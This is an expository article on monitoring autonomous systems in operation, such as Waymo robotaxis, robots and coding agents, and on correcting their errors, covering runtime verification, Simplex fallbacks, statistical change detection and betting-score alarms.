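# Monitoring Autonomous Systems in Operation and Correcting Their Errors by Continual Learning

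## What it means to monitor and correct a system in operation

An autonomous system is a vehicle, robot or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without human approval of each one. Monitoring it in operation means watching it after its developers have tested and released it, to notice errors early. Correcting it means changing the system, or the conditions in which it may run, so that the same error does not recur. Engineers have long done both, but machine learning has made them harder. Developers train a model on examples instead of writing down every rule, and nobody can tell from inspecting the finished model what it will do in situations the examples didn't cover. Machine learning has also given developers a new way to correct errors, by training the model further.

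A driverless taxi, such as those Waymo runs in several US cities, steers, brakes and picks its route with nobody at the wheel. A manipulation robot handles objects with an arm and a gripper. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the running example of an imaginary robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. A coding agent is a language model with access to a computer. When asked to fix a bug, it reads files, edits them, runs tests and uses the results to decide what to do next.

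### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, typically a defect in the design or the software.

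One wrong decision by a Waymo taxi illustrates the difference between a failure, an error and a fault. On 20 April 2026 the empty taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. A creek in San Antonio swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The failure is the car ending up in the water. The error is the decision, some seconds earlier, to slow down instead of stopping, even though the sensors had worked. The fault is whatever in the driving software made that decision possible. Waymo left the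 report's field for the cause empty. People can usually see the failure and reconstruct the error from logs, but they have to infer the fault.

All 3,791 cars that Waymo recalled had that fault. In nearly all of them it was dormant, in the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, because it produces an error only when a car meets deep water on a fast road. Many errors never become failures, because the next camera image overwrites a wrong estimate before anything depends on it. An error that is present but undetected is called latent, and the time it stays latent is the time a monitor has to prevent a failure. The chain can also continue from one system into another. When a coding agent delivers a defective function, the agent's failure becomes a fault in the product that contains the function, and it may lie dormant there for months.

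### Why testing before release falls short

Developers find the common faults before release. The faults that remain in large and complex software are mostly what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, meaning that they become active only under intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which are rare and hard to reproduce. A situation that comes up once in a million rides has about a one per cent chance of appearing in a trial of ten thousand, but Waymo gives over half a million rides a week, so its fleet will meet that situation roughly every two weeks. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan, November 2026) describes a situation of this sort, the rolling road block, in which a police car joins the freeway, switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, often because there is debris to clear ahead. A Waymo taxi tried to get past,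 whereas human drivers who have never seen a rolling road block tend to hang back.

The surroundings also change after the test. Road crews close lanes overnight, and in July 2026 Waymo recalled cars that could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either did not recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Sometimes the owner makes the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of machines with physical bodies, notes that a test with one gripper, payload or workspace does not show that the robot will work properly once any of these is different.

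Long tasks add another difficulty because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time, assuming the steps are independent and it never corrects its mistakes. In practice, agents do catch some of their mistakes, and the steps are not fully independent. A robot that picks up the wrong cup can wash it perfectly and put it in the right place, but every later step depends on the first mistake. Such an error may become apparent only after physical contact, or when few ways to recover remain.

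Testing is still necessary when a system is monitored and corrected in operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a clean record in use may reflect light use, cautious operators, poor reporting or luck. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on the validation of AI agents, treats checks in operation as a necessary layer that cannot replace the other layers of validation. It also finds that most papers on monitoring specify a local safeguard without connecting it to the system's requirements, its simulations or the records an auditor would need.

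### The cycle and its two speeds

Monitoring and correction form a loop: observe, detect, respond, diagnose, correct, check the correction, release it, and observe again. The first three steps have to happen as fast as the machine operates, while diagnosis through release takes as long as people and their test equipment need.

Observing a system means keeping a trace, which is a record of what the system perceived, reasoned, did and brought about. A monitor is a component or process that detects problems by comparing what it observes with a rule or expectation, and raises an alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that designers specify, for each condition they monitor, which assumption is at stake, which signal shows it and how often that signal arrives, what threshold counts as a breach, what must happen after a breach and by when, and who has the authority to close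 the matter. The deadline matters most for safety, because an alarm that comes too late for anyone to intervene cannot prevent an accident.

The response to an alarm is often a fallback, a simpler and trusted behaviour that takes over. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes an arrangement called Simplex, in which an unverified advanced controller runs alongside a verified simple one, and switching logic decides which is in control. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds people to the design for automated vehicles. On-board monitors check the individual car, a remote control centre oversees the fleet, and a human operator takes over when the car cannot resolve a problem itself. Braking to a halt is a reasonable fallback for most cars but a bad one for a robot that is balancing or holding a heavy load. Software agents that work for weeks on design files and simulations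 may have no single safe controller to switch to, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

The slow half begins with diagnosis. If the robot's gripper closes without the cup in it, the estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may not have suited the cup, or the arm may have moved too late. As Gao and colleagues note, the missed grasp alone does not show which of these was the cause, and each calls for a different repair. The correction may be a new rule, a changed map, a narrower permission or further training. Somebody then has to check it, because changing a system in use is development work and can introduce new faults. A case that worked before an update and fails after it is a regression, and a better average score can hide many regressions.

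Waymo's cases show how far apart the two speeds are. In the flood the car slowed within seconds, which was not enough. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooded fast roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and when the company filed the report on 6 May it was still developing the final remedy. Operators use such restrictions on where a system may operate until a repair is ready. Another repair took about half a year. On 8 May a Waymo taxi stopped at an officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, rolled forward and collided with another vehicle. The updates began in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a secondary account of the filing, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits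 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The loop may also have to run again for much the same problem. Engadget reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that Waymo resumed freeway rides in the summer of 2026 after the trouble with construction zones, but had paused them again by November because cars were entering closed lanes.

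### What there is to observe, and how late it comes

A monitor can examine a system's inputs, such as camera images, joint positions or the text of a request, before the system has decided anything. Next it can examine internal states, such as the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and then the outputs, which are the plans or commands the system proposes. All of these signals are available before the system affects the world. Actions come next, and they can differ from the command when a wheel slips or a program fails to run.

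Outcomes take longer to observe, and how much longer depends on the task. A robot may detect within a second whether it is holding a cup, but to tell whether it has washed the cup clean, somebody has to define "clean" and measure it. A bug in code written by an agent may surface months after the agent has finished. Complaints from outside usually come last. NHTSA opened its investigation into how Waymo cars behave around stopped school buses after a media report of a single incident. In December 2025, the CBS News article *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had made its own count of illegal passes.

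Early signals leave time to act but are only indirect evidence that something is wrong. Late signals are close to the ground truth, the correct answer or true outcome used to judge a decision, but they may arrive after the damage is done. Slow trends fall between the two. For example, a robot that replans more and more often, takes longer over the same job or needs more human help may be losing its safety margin even though no single run has failed.

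### How to score a monitor

Four quantities describe how good a monitor is. The detection rate is the share of failures that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of failure-free runs or time steps that it flags. Detection delay is the time from the start of a problem to the alarm, and lead time is the time from the alarm to the failure. The eight one-minute runs below are invented.

| Run | Problem starts | Alarm | Failure | Detection delay | Lead time |
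|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 s | 26 s | 40 s | 6 s | 14 s |
| 2 | 10 s | 30 s | 35 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 15 s | 52 s | 50 s | 37 s | none |
| 4 | 25 s | none | 45 s | – | – |
| 5 | none | 12 s | none | – | – |
| 6 to 8 | none | none | none | – | – |

The monitor flagged three of the four failures, a detection rate of 75 per cent. In run 3, however, the alarm came two seconds after the failure, so counting only alarms that came in time gives a rate of 50 per cent. The false alarm rate also depends on what is counted. The monitor raised an alarm in one of the four runs without a failure, a rate of 25 per cent, but if it makes one judgement a second, it was wrong in one of 240 time steps, or 0.4 per cent. A published rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what its author counted. When failures are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true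 ones. Whether a lead time is long enough depends on the response. The five seconds of warning in run 2 would let most cars brake to a stop from 40 mph on a dry road, but would give a remote operator hardly any time to understand the scene.

### Distribution shift and continual learning

Much of what monitors look for goes under the name of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use. Write x for an input and y for the correct answer to it. The training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), and shift means that the data in use follow another. Statisticians distinguish three main types:

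- In covariate shift P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. A taxi trained in a dry city starts work in a rainy one, where the images look different and a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
- In label shift, or prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. The school holidays end, and stopped school buses become common but look as they always did.
- In concept shift, or concept drift, P(y | x) changes. A software library alters its interface, so the same request to a coding agent now needs different code.

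Concept shift is hard to detect because, if only P(y | x) has changed, the inputs look exactly as before, and a monitor cannot find the problem without some ground truth. An out-of-distribution input is a narrower concept, meaning a single input unlike those in the training data. Such an input need not cause an error, and errors also occur without one, as with the flooded taxi, which had recognised the water.

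Continual learning is further training or updating of a system on data that arrive over time, with the aim of preserving what it already does well. It differs from ordinary adjustment during a task. When the robot sees that the cup has moved and reaches for the new place, its next action changes but its weights, the numbers set by training, do not. It can also store a record of the episode and consult it later without changing its weights. Training on such records does change the weights, and Gao and colleagues hold that new weights need validation before release. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data. Waymo first responded to the flood by restricting where and when its cars could drive, which did not train them to handle water.

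Judging how well the cycle works takes several kinds of evidence. Theory can establish what a monitor or a training method guarantees, and under which assumptions. In controlled experiments researchers know the ground truth, so they can measure how many failures a monitor catches, how early it catches them and how many false alarms it raises, and whether a correction holds without causing regressions. Records from deployed systems can show what goes wrong in real use, who notices it first and whether the repair lasts. Surveys describe what organisations do in practice, and legal rules set out what they are required to do.

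## Checking behaviour against written rules: what theory guarantees

If engineers can write a requirement down exactly, a program can check it while the system runs. Computer scientists call this runtime verification. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) places it between testing, which takes little effort but is incomplete, and formal verification, which proves a property for every run of a model of the system but scales badly to machines that move through the physical world. A runtime monitor checks only the current run, so it needs no model of the system, as Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, and it works on a black box such as a trained network.

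### From a sentence to an automaton

Take the rule "whenever the sensors report an obstacle, braking starts within two seconds". Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". If the monitor receives one observation per second, the rule becomes

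G (obstacle → (brake ∨ X brake ∨ X X brake))

The formula requires that whenever there is an obstacle report, the brakes are on at that step or one of the next two. This resolves ambiguities in the English sentence. For example, a car that is already braking when the report arrives complies. With one observation per second, the formula cannot distinguish braking after 1.1 seconds from braking after 1.9. Timed versions of the logic can, and Bauer and colleagues also build monitors for one of them, though the construction is more complicated.

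A program then translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another with each observation. This rule needs four states. An obstacle without braking takes the automaton from "clear" to "two seconds left". Each further second without braking takes it first to "one second left" and then to "violated", which it cannot leave. Braking in time returns it to "clear". A new obstacle report during the countdown changes nothing, because the older deadline expires first and braking in time for it also meets the newer one.

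| Second | Observation | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | clear | undecided |
| 1 | obstacle | two seconds left | undecided |
| 2 | nothing | one second left | undecided |
| 3 | brakes on | clear | undecided |
| 4 | nothing | clear | undecided |
| 5 | obstacle | two seconds left | undecided |
| 6 | obstacle | one second left | undecided |
| 7 | nothing | violated | violated |

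Bauer and colleagues give a construction that works for any LTL formula. It uses two automata that read infinite sequences, one accepting every sequence that obeys the rule and the other every sequence that breaks it. An algorithm marks a state of either automaton as dead if the automaton accepts no continuation from that state. Both automata then read the observations as they arrive. The verdict is "violated" once every state the first automaton could be in is dead, because no continuation can then obey the rule, and "satisfied" once the same is true of the second, because no continuation can then break it. Until then the rule is undecided. The last step merges the two automata into the smallest single machine that gives the same verdicts.

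Bauer and colleagues prove that this machine gives its verdict at the first observation that determines it. In the worst case, the machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and no construction of a single deterministic machine can avoid that. Their software avoids part of this growth by building states only as it needs them. Concurrent systems, in which some events have no fixed order, are harder still. The size of the monitor in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. A four-state monitor like the one above, however, takes very little computation to run.

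### Satisfied, violated, undecided

The car in the table braked in time at second 3, but the verdict stayed "undecided". It could never have become "satisfied", because the car might always ignore the next obstacle. Other rules allow both definite verdicts. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, a program must not start a parallel thread before it has finished initialising. A thread that starts too early breaks the rule for good. Otherwise, the rule holds for good once initialisation finishes, and the monitor can switch off.

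A finite trace can never show a violation of a rule that says "eventually" without a deadline, such as "the taxi eventually reaches its destination", because the taxi could still arrive later. The braking rule without "within two seconds" is even less useful to a monitor. Any finite trace could continue with braking after every obstacle, or with an obstacle after which the car never brakes, so the monitor can never declare the rule satisfied or violated. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a verdict, and "good" or "bad" if it already settles the verdict. The practical remedy is to add a deadline, which someone has to choose.

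A monitor could instead treat the observations so far as a complete run and answer yes or no. In the table, it would then report a violation at second 1 and withdraw it at second 3. Bauer and colleagues consider two-valued verdicts misleading for this reason. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) also argues for keeping the infinite-trace meaning of the formulas, since a monitor observes only the beginning of a behaviour that continues.

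### Graded verdicts

Even the earliest verdict that logic allows can come too late, because the automaton treats every continuation as possible, including one in which a car doing 40 mph stops within a metre. Many monitors therefore compute what Schirmer calls a quantitative verdict, a number that measures how far the system is from breaking the rule, or how badly it has broken it.

Suppose the rule is to stay at least 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and readings taken every half second give distances of 12, 9, 7, 5.5 and 4.8 metres. A yes-or-no monitor reports no violation until the fifth reading. The graded verdict is the distance minus five, which gives 7, 4, 2, 0.5 and −0.2, so an alarm set at 2 metres goes off at the third reading, one second earlier. The margin can also be measured in time. If the rule is to brake within two seconds of an obstacle report, braking after 0.3 seconds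 leaves a margin of 1.7 seconds.

For a rule that must always hold, the grade over a period is the smallest margin in that period. For a rule that must eventually hold, it is the largest margin, and for two rules joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two grades. A whole rulebook can be reduced to one number this way, though somebody has to decide how many metres of margin count the same as one second. The extra warning brings false alarms, because many cars that come within 7 metres drop back again without help. A margin of 2 metres is also much less safe at 40 mph than at walking pace, and the grade alone doesn't show whether the car can still recover.

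### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

Lui Sha set out the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and a simple check tests whether its result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

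It may be impossible to check whether a steering command is "correct", but the switch can check where the command would lead. Engineers first work out the recoverable states, those from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. The switch passes any command that keeps the system inside this set and otherwise hands control to the trusted controller. The set excludes some states in which nothing bad has happened yet. A car travelling at 40 mph towards a wall 10 metres away has hit nothing but cannot brake in time, so a switch that waits for the system to break the safety rule acts too late.

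The proof is that the system starts in a recoverable state and, at each step, either the untrusted command or the trusted controller keeps it in one. This does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a human pilot. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex, optimised software for normal flight and a secondary controller based on control laws from the older 747. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise.

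Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify for the guarantee to hold. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the switch, the simple part must run on time, and the simple part must work correctly despite every fault that the designers have assumed possible. For the simple part to run on time, the interval between the first detectable sign of danger and the failure must be longer than the time needed to detect the danger, switch controllers and recover.

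This condition is stricter than necessary for a braking car, because the car takes longer to reach the obstacle as it slows. The requirement is easier to calculate in metres. At 40 mph, the car travels about 11 metres while the monitor takes half a second to detect an obstacle and a tenth of a second to switch. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car then needs another 23 metres to stop. The trusted detector must find the obstacle from at least 34 metres away, or the car must drive more slowly.

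### Needless fallbacks

Simplex guarantees limit how badly things can go but not how often the trusted controller interrupts, so a car that never moves satisfies all of them. A cautious monitor causes many interruptions. Perception Simplex, a version for cars, checks the learned obstacle detector against a simple geometric one that works on lidar, a laser range sensor. A proof shows that the geometric detector finds any obstacle taller than a minimum height that increases with distance. But the detector does not account for lanes, so it treats everything in view as if it were in the car's path, and the only response is to stop.

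Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, reply to this objection by letting the monitor use some outputs of the learned system, which certification standards normally forbid. They draw the driving software as a graph in which faults travel along the arrows and ask what each learned function has to do with the obstacle detector under watch:

- The monitor may use a function with no path to or from the obstacle detector. Lane detection is their example.
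- It may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a shared preprocessing stage. One fault there could mislead both the detector and the monitor that should catch its mistakes.
- They exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because the link would create a loop that their proof does not cover.

With lane information, the monitor brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. A fault in obstacle detection alone still cannot cause a collision, so the original guarantee holds. But if lane detection fails at the same time, the new design is somewhat worse than the old. If both functions are faulty and each fault has a 50% chance of passing along each arrow, the probability of a wrong driving decision is 50% under Perception Simplex, 62.5% under Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no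 monitor. Bansal and colleagues answer that a car with wrong lane estimates is in danger anyway, and that every Simplex design assumes that some parts work, such as the brakes. Their answer is reasonable but incomplete. The guarantee does not cover a single fault that spoils both outputs at once without any arrow between them, which could happen when both come from one neural network, because such outputs usually share the network's early layers.

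They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs per setting and no other traffic. When the learned system missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in every run without a monitor and in none with one. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, there were no crashes, but the car finished its route in one run out of ten with Perception Simplex and in seven with Synergistic Simplex. Another link in the design sends the monitor's constraints back to the planner, so that the car can steer round the obstacle instead of stopping. In a different simulator, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. No single car has yet run with both links. The proofs and the tests assume static obstacles and working sensors, so they cover a parked lorry but not a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

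### When the monitor receives false facts

If the camera misses an obstacle, "obstacle" never becomes true, and the automaton in the table stays in "clear" while the car drives into the obstacle. The guarantees of runtime verification apply to the information the monitor receives, and in an autonomous system most of that information comes from perception, which can be wrong. One answer is to add an independent source simple enough to verify, such as the geometric lidar detector. This works for detecting that an obstacle exists, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent for recognizing a police officer's hand signal.

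Another answer is to let the monitor withhold a verdict when it lacks information. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) treats "known to be true" and "known to be false" as separate facts, so that neither holds when the available information doesn't settle the matter. On an example trace, a standard monitor wrongly found one rule satisfied and another violated, while the extended monitor gave no definite verdict on either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes that perception components follow the same principle. They should pass on their uncertainty and the conditions under which their output is reliable, and report "unknown" when those conditions fail. This helps when a camera system can estimate its uncertainty, but the monitor still receives a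 false fact if the system reports a wrong result with high confidence.

With a probabilistic model of the system, a monitor can report a risk instead of "unknown". The risk is the probability that the system breaks the rule within a set number of steps. One such model is the hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves between states with certain probabilities while an observer sees only noisy signals of the state. The monitor calculates the risk from the signals so far. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn these models from simulated runs. Because limited data cannot determine a probability exactly, they learn a range for each one, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the ranges allows.

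Suppose an aircraft is coming in to land, a vehicle is on the runway in 10% of landings, and the camera is right 90% of the time. After one report of a clear runway, the probability that a vehicle is there is about 1.2%. If the data show only that the rate of vehicles on the runway is between 5% and 30%, the cautious monitor uses 30% and reports a risk of about 4.5%.

Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor never reports less risk than the best possible estimator working from the same signals. They also prove that the ranges converge to the true values as the data grow without limit, provided the model has the right set of states. This convergence doesn't guarantee that the ranges contain the true values after any particular number of runs. Even the best possible estimator can be wrong about a given landing, because it also relies only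 on the camera.

The researchers tested the method against two model-free monitors, which learn to predict risk directly from the signals. One used regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction, a statistical way of putting error bounds on predictions. The tasks included landings with vehicles on the ground, two robots avoiding each other, and snakes and ladders. On all but the largest tasks, the interval models missed fewer dangerous runs than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold. The one exception was a snakes-and-ladders model from which the researchers had removed some state variables. The interval models' false alarm rates stayed close to the ideal. Both model-free monitors were clearly less accurate. Ordinary Markov models, which use single values instead of ranges, underestimated the risk in almost half the runs of one robot task.

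The comparison somewhat favours the Markov approach, which, unlike the model-free monitors, starts with a list of the possible states and transitions. Skurka and colleagues also attribute the conformal monitor's poor results to its design for systems without randomness. Scale is a more serious problem. The two largest landing models had about 11,000 and 22,000 states, far fewer than a city street, yet no method came near the ideal monitor on either, and the larger one hit the 12-hour time limit.

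### Rules nobody wrote

A monitor for written rules cannot detect a breach of a rule that is missing from its list. In the rolling road block, for example, a monitor based on stopping distances would raise no alarm at a taxi that overtakes the weaving police car with room to spare, because the taxi could stop safely at any moment. A rule against such overtaking is easy to write after the incident.

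Defenders of the approach reply that much of the list already exists. Aviation has decades of safety documents, and Schirmer shows how to turn their requirements into properties that a monitor can check. He also extends behaviour trees, a common way to program robots, so that engineers can use the structure of existing programs to add monitors to them. Zheng and colleagues propose using language models to extract candidate rules from ordinary-language documents. Before trusting a rule, they would check that it is well formed, that some behaviour could satisfy it, that it traces back to an actual requirement, and that it fits the system's observed behaviour. These checks can expose a bad rule, but a list whose rules all pass may still be incomplete.

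Simplex is a stronger answer because it does not need a list of dangerous situations. A rule that the car must always be able to stop before an obstacle covers every cause of hitting one, including causes nobody has thought of. But somebody still has to name each harm, and this rule does not cover driving into a flood or ignoring a police officer. Harms that nobody has named can only be addressed by looking for signs of trouble in the data, with statistical alarms or detectors trained on earlier failures.

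## Detecting change from data: what statistics allows

A statistical alarm needs a number from each task, such as 1 for an error and 0 for none, and a description of how that number varies when the system is working properly. Even a system that is working properly sometimes makes several errors close together by chance, so the monitor has to collect results until chance is an unlikely explanation. If the system has a real fault, it continues to cause errors during that time.

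### The cumulative sum test

Suppose a warehouse robot gets 1% of its tasks wrong, and engineers want to know if that rate doubles. They can score each result by its log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability if the robot has degraded to its probability if the robot is normal. An error is twice as likely if the robot has degraded, so it scores ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693. A correct result is slightly less likely, so it scores ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102. If the results are independent, the sum of the scores measures the evidence that the robot has degraded.

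A plain running total makes a poor alarm, because months of good work push it so far below zero that a new problem takes months to show. The statistician E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with the cumulative sum test, which goes back to zero whenever the total would turn negative:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x))), with an alarm when S(t) reaches h

Here x is the result of task t, and p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities in the normal and the degraded state. Resetting at zero is equivalent to trying every starting time for the problem and keeping the one with the most evidence. In the example, about 68 correct tasks cancel one error, so the sum keeps falling back to zero at a 1% error rate, where there are 99 correct tasks per error, and climbs at a 2% rate, where there are 49.

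The threshold h determines how often false alarms occur. While the robot is working normally, the likelihood ratio computed from any one starting time has an average of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches eʰ is at most 1 in eʰ. The test adds a new starting time with every task, so false alarms are at least eʰ tasks apart on average. To allow at most one false alarm per 100,000 tasks on average, the engineers set h to ln 100,000, or about 11.5.

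### How fast any test can be

Once the robot has degraded, the sum climbs at an average rate per task called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p₁(x) ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x))

The divergence D is zero if the two states produce the same results equally often, and it grows as the results become easier to tell apart. For a rise from 1% to 2% it is 0.0039, so the sum takes about 2,900 tasks (11.5/0.0039) to reach the threshold. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can do much better. As the mean time T between false alarms grows, the shortest average delay that any test can guarantee, whenever the change comes, approaches ln T / D.

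| Rise in error rate | Divergence per task | Tasks until the alarm | Errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 2,900 | 59 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.041 | 280 | 14 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.144 | 80 | 8 |

Because of the logarithm, allowing only one false alarm per million tasks, a tenth as many, lengthens the delay by just a fifth. The size of the change and the number of tasks that people check matter far more. A fleet with half a million rides a week completes 2,900 rides in about an hour, while a single robot with 50 tasks a day needs two months to complete as many tasks. If people check only one task in 20, the delay grows to 58,000 tasks. An alarm after 59 errors may be acceptable for misplaced parcels but not for collisions.

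The engineers also have to guess the degraded rate in advance. If they design the test for a rise to 10% and the rate rises only to 2%, the sum still falls on average, and only a chance cluster of errors sets off the alarm. If they design it for a rise to 2% and the rate rises to 10%, the test still detects the rise, but takes about 190 tasks instead of 80. It therefore makes sense to design for the smallest rise that matters.

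### Alarms that may be read at any time

Page's test is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. So is an ordinary significance test at the 5% level if the analyst repeats it after every task, because the 5% error rate holds only for a single test on a sample of a size fixed beforehand.

A betting score limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each result, stakes part of it at odds that are fair if all is well. In that case the expected capital never exceeds 1, and Ville's inequality states that the probability of the capital ever reaching 1/a is at most a. To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 1/a, which happens with probability q. The expected capital is then at least q/a and at most 1, so q is at most a. An alarm that goes off when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going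 off while all is well, however often somebody checks.

The robot's likelihood ratio is such a score. It doubles the capital after an error and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after a correct task, which is a fair bet at a 1% error rate. If the rate is 2% from the start, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 770 tasks. But if the robot first works normally for 10,000 tasks, the gambler loses almost everything, and the alarm then takes about 8,700 tasks after the rate rises to 2%. Page's reset avoids this delay but gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) consider that limit overly strong for monitoring over a set period. They offer a variant for this case that adds up the evidence from all starting times and limits how often false alarms occur on average.

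### Betting against a safety certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply betting scores to barrier certificates, a kind of safety proof. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, a run that starts where B is 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region. But when B is a neural network trained on examples, nobody can be sure that it never rises on average, particularly after the system's surroundings have changed.

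The monitor bets that B will rise. After each step it multiplies its score by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is a stake fixed before the step. If the certificate is valid, the bet's expected gain is zero or negative, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms. The stake grows when B has recently been rising and drops to zero when B has been falling, so a steady rise compounds while the effect of a single jump soon fades. With a valid certificate and a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 0.9% of runs from any of 1,000 starting states. When an added disturbance made another certificate invalid, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of the starting states.

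The researchers also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack, while the researchers introduced faults such as turning its movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without a monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. This fell to 19 when the monitor's alarms were used to stop the arm. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

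The drop from 83 to 19 exits depends on an "impatient" threshold, which is lower at the start of a run and raises the proven limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs, sometimes within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence could accumulate. The monitor also raised an alarm in 137 of the faulty runs, although only 83 would have ended outside the workspace. This is because it tests whether the certificate still holds and does not predict exits. For the same reason, an arm can move towards the edge without an alarm as long as its movements fit the certificate.

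Each run has its own limit on the probability of a false alarm. At 10% per run, a thousand healthy runs could produce a hundred false alarms on average. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing one overall limit among the runs, which raises the alarm threshold in each and may make real changes harder to detect.

### Separating harmful from harmless change

A betting score does not require a known error rate. A conformal test martingale, the version that Prinster and colleagues build on, ranks each new prediction error among earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely, each rank is equally likely too. The gambler bets against the ranks being equally likely. Robotics researchers also use such ranks to set alarm thresholds. However, any change can set off the alarm, including an improvement. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground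 Truth* (2026) stresses that harmless shifts should not trigger costly intervention.

In Prinster and colleagues' example, a hospital model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become younger, the inputs change but the predictions get easier. Their method estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and gives the old errors matching weights before ranking the new one. A second monitor looks at the inputs alone, and the two together suggest a diagnosis:

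- If only the input monitor reacts, the shift is mild and the weights have absorbed it.
- If both react, the inputs have moved too far from the training data for the weights to help.
- If only the main monitor reacts, the right answers have probably changed.

When inputs and answers change together, both monitors react and the method attributes the change to the inputs alone. In a test on medical spending data, the ordinary version raised alarms after a harmless shift, but the weighted version did not. After a change in the answers, the weighted version needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations in three datasets to detect it. A method that tracks the losses directly needed 537, 603 and 803 under the same 1% limit on false alarms. The first four versions of *WATCH* contained a wrong theorem. The corrected theorem adds the condition that the order of past observations, as opposed to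 their values, carries no information about the next one. The practical method already met this condition, so the experimental results remain valid.

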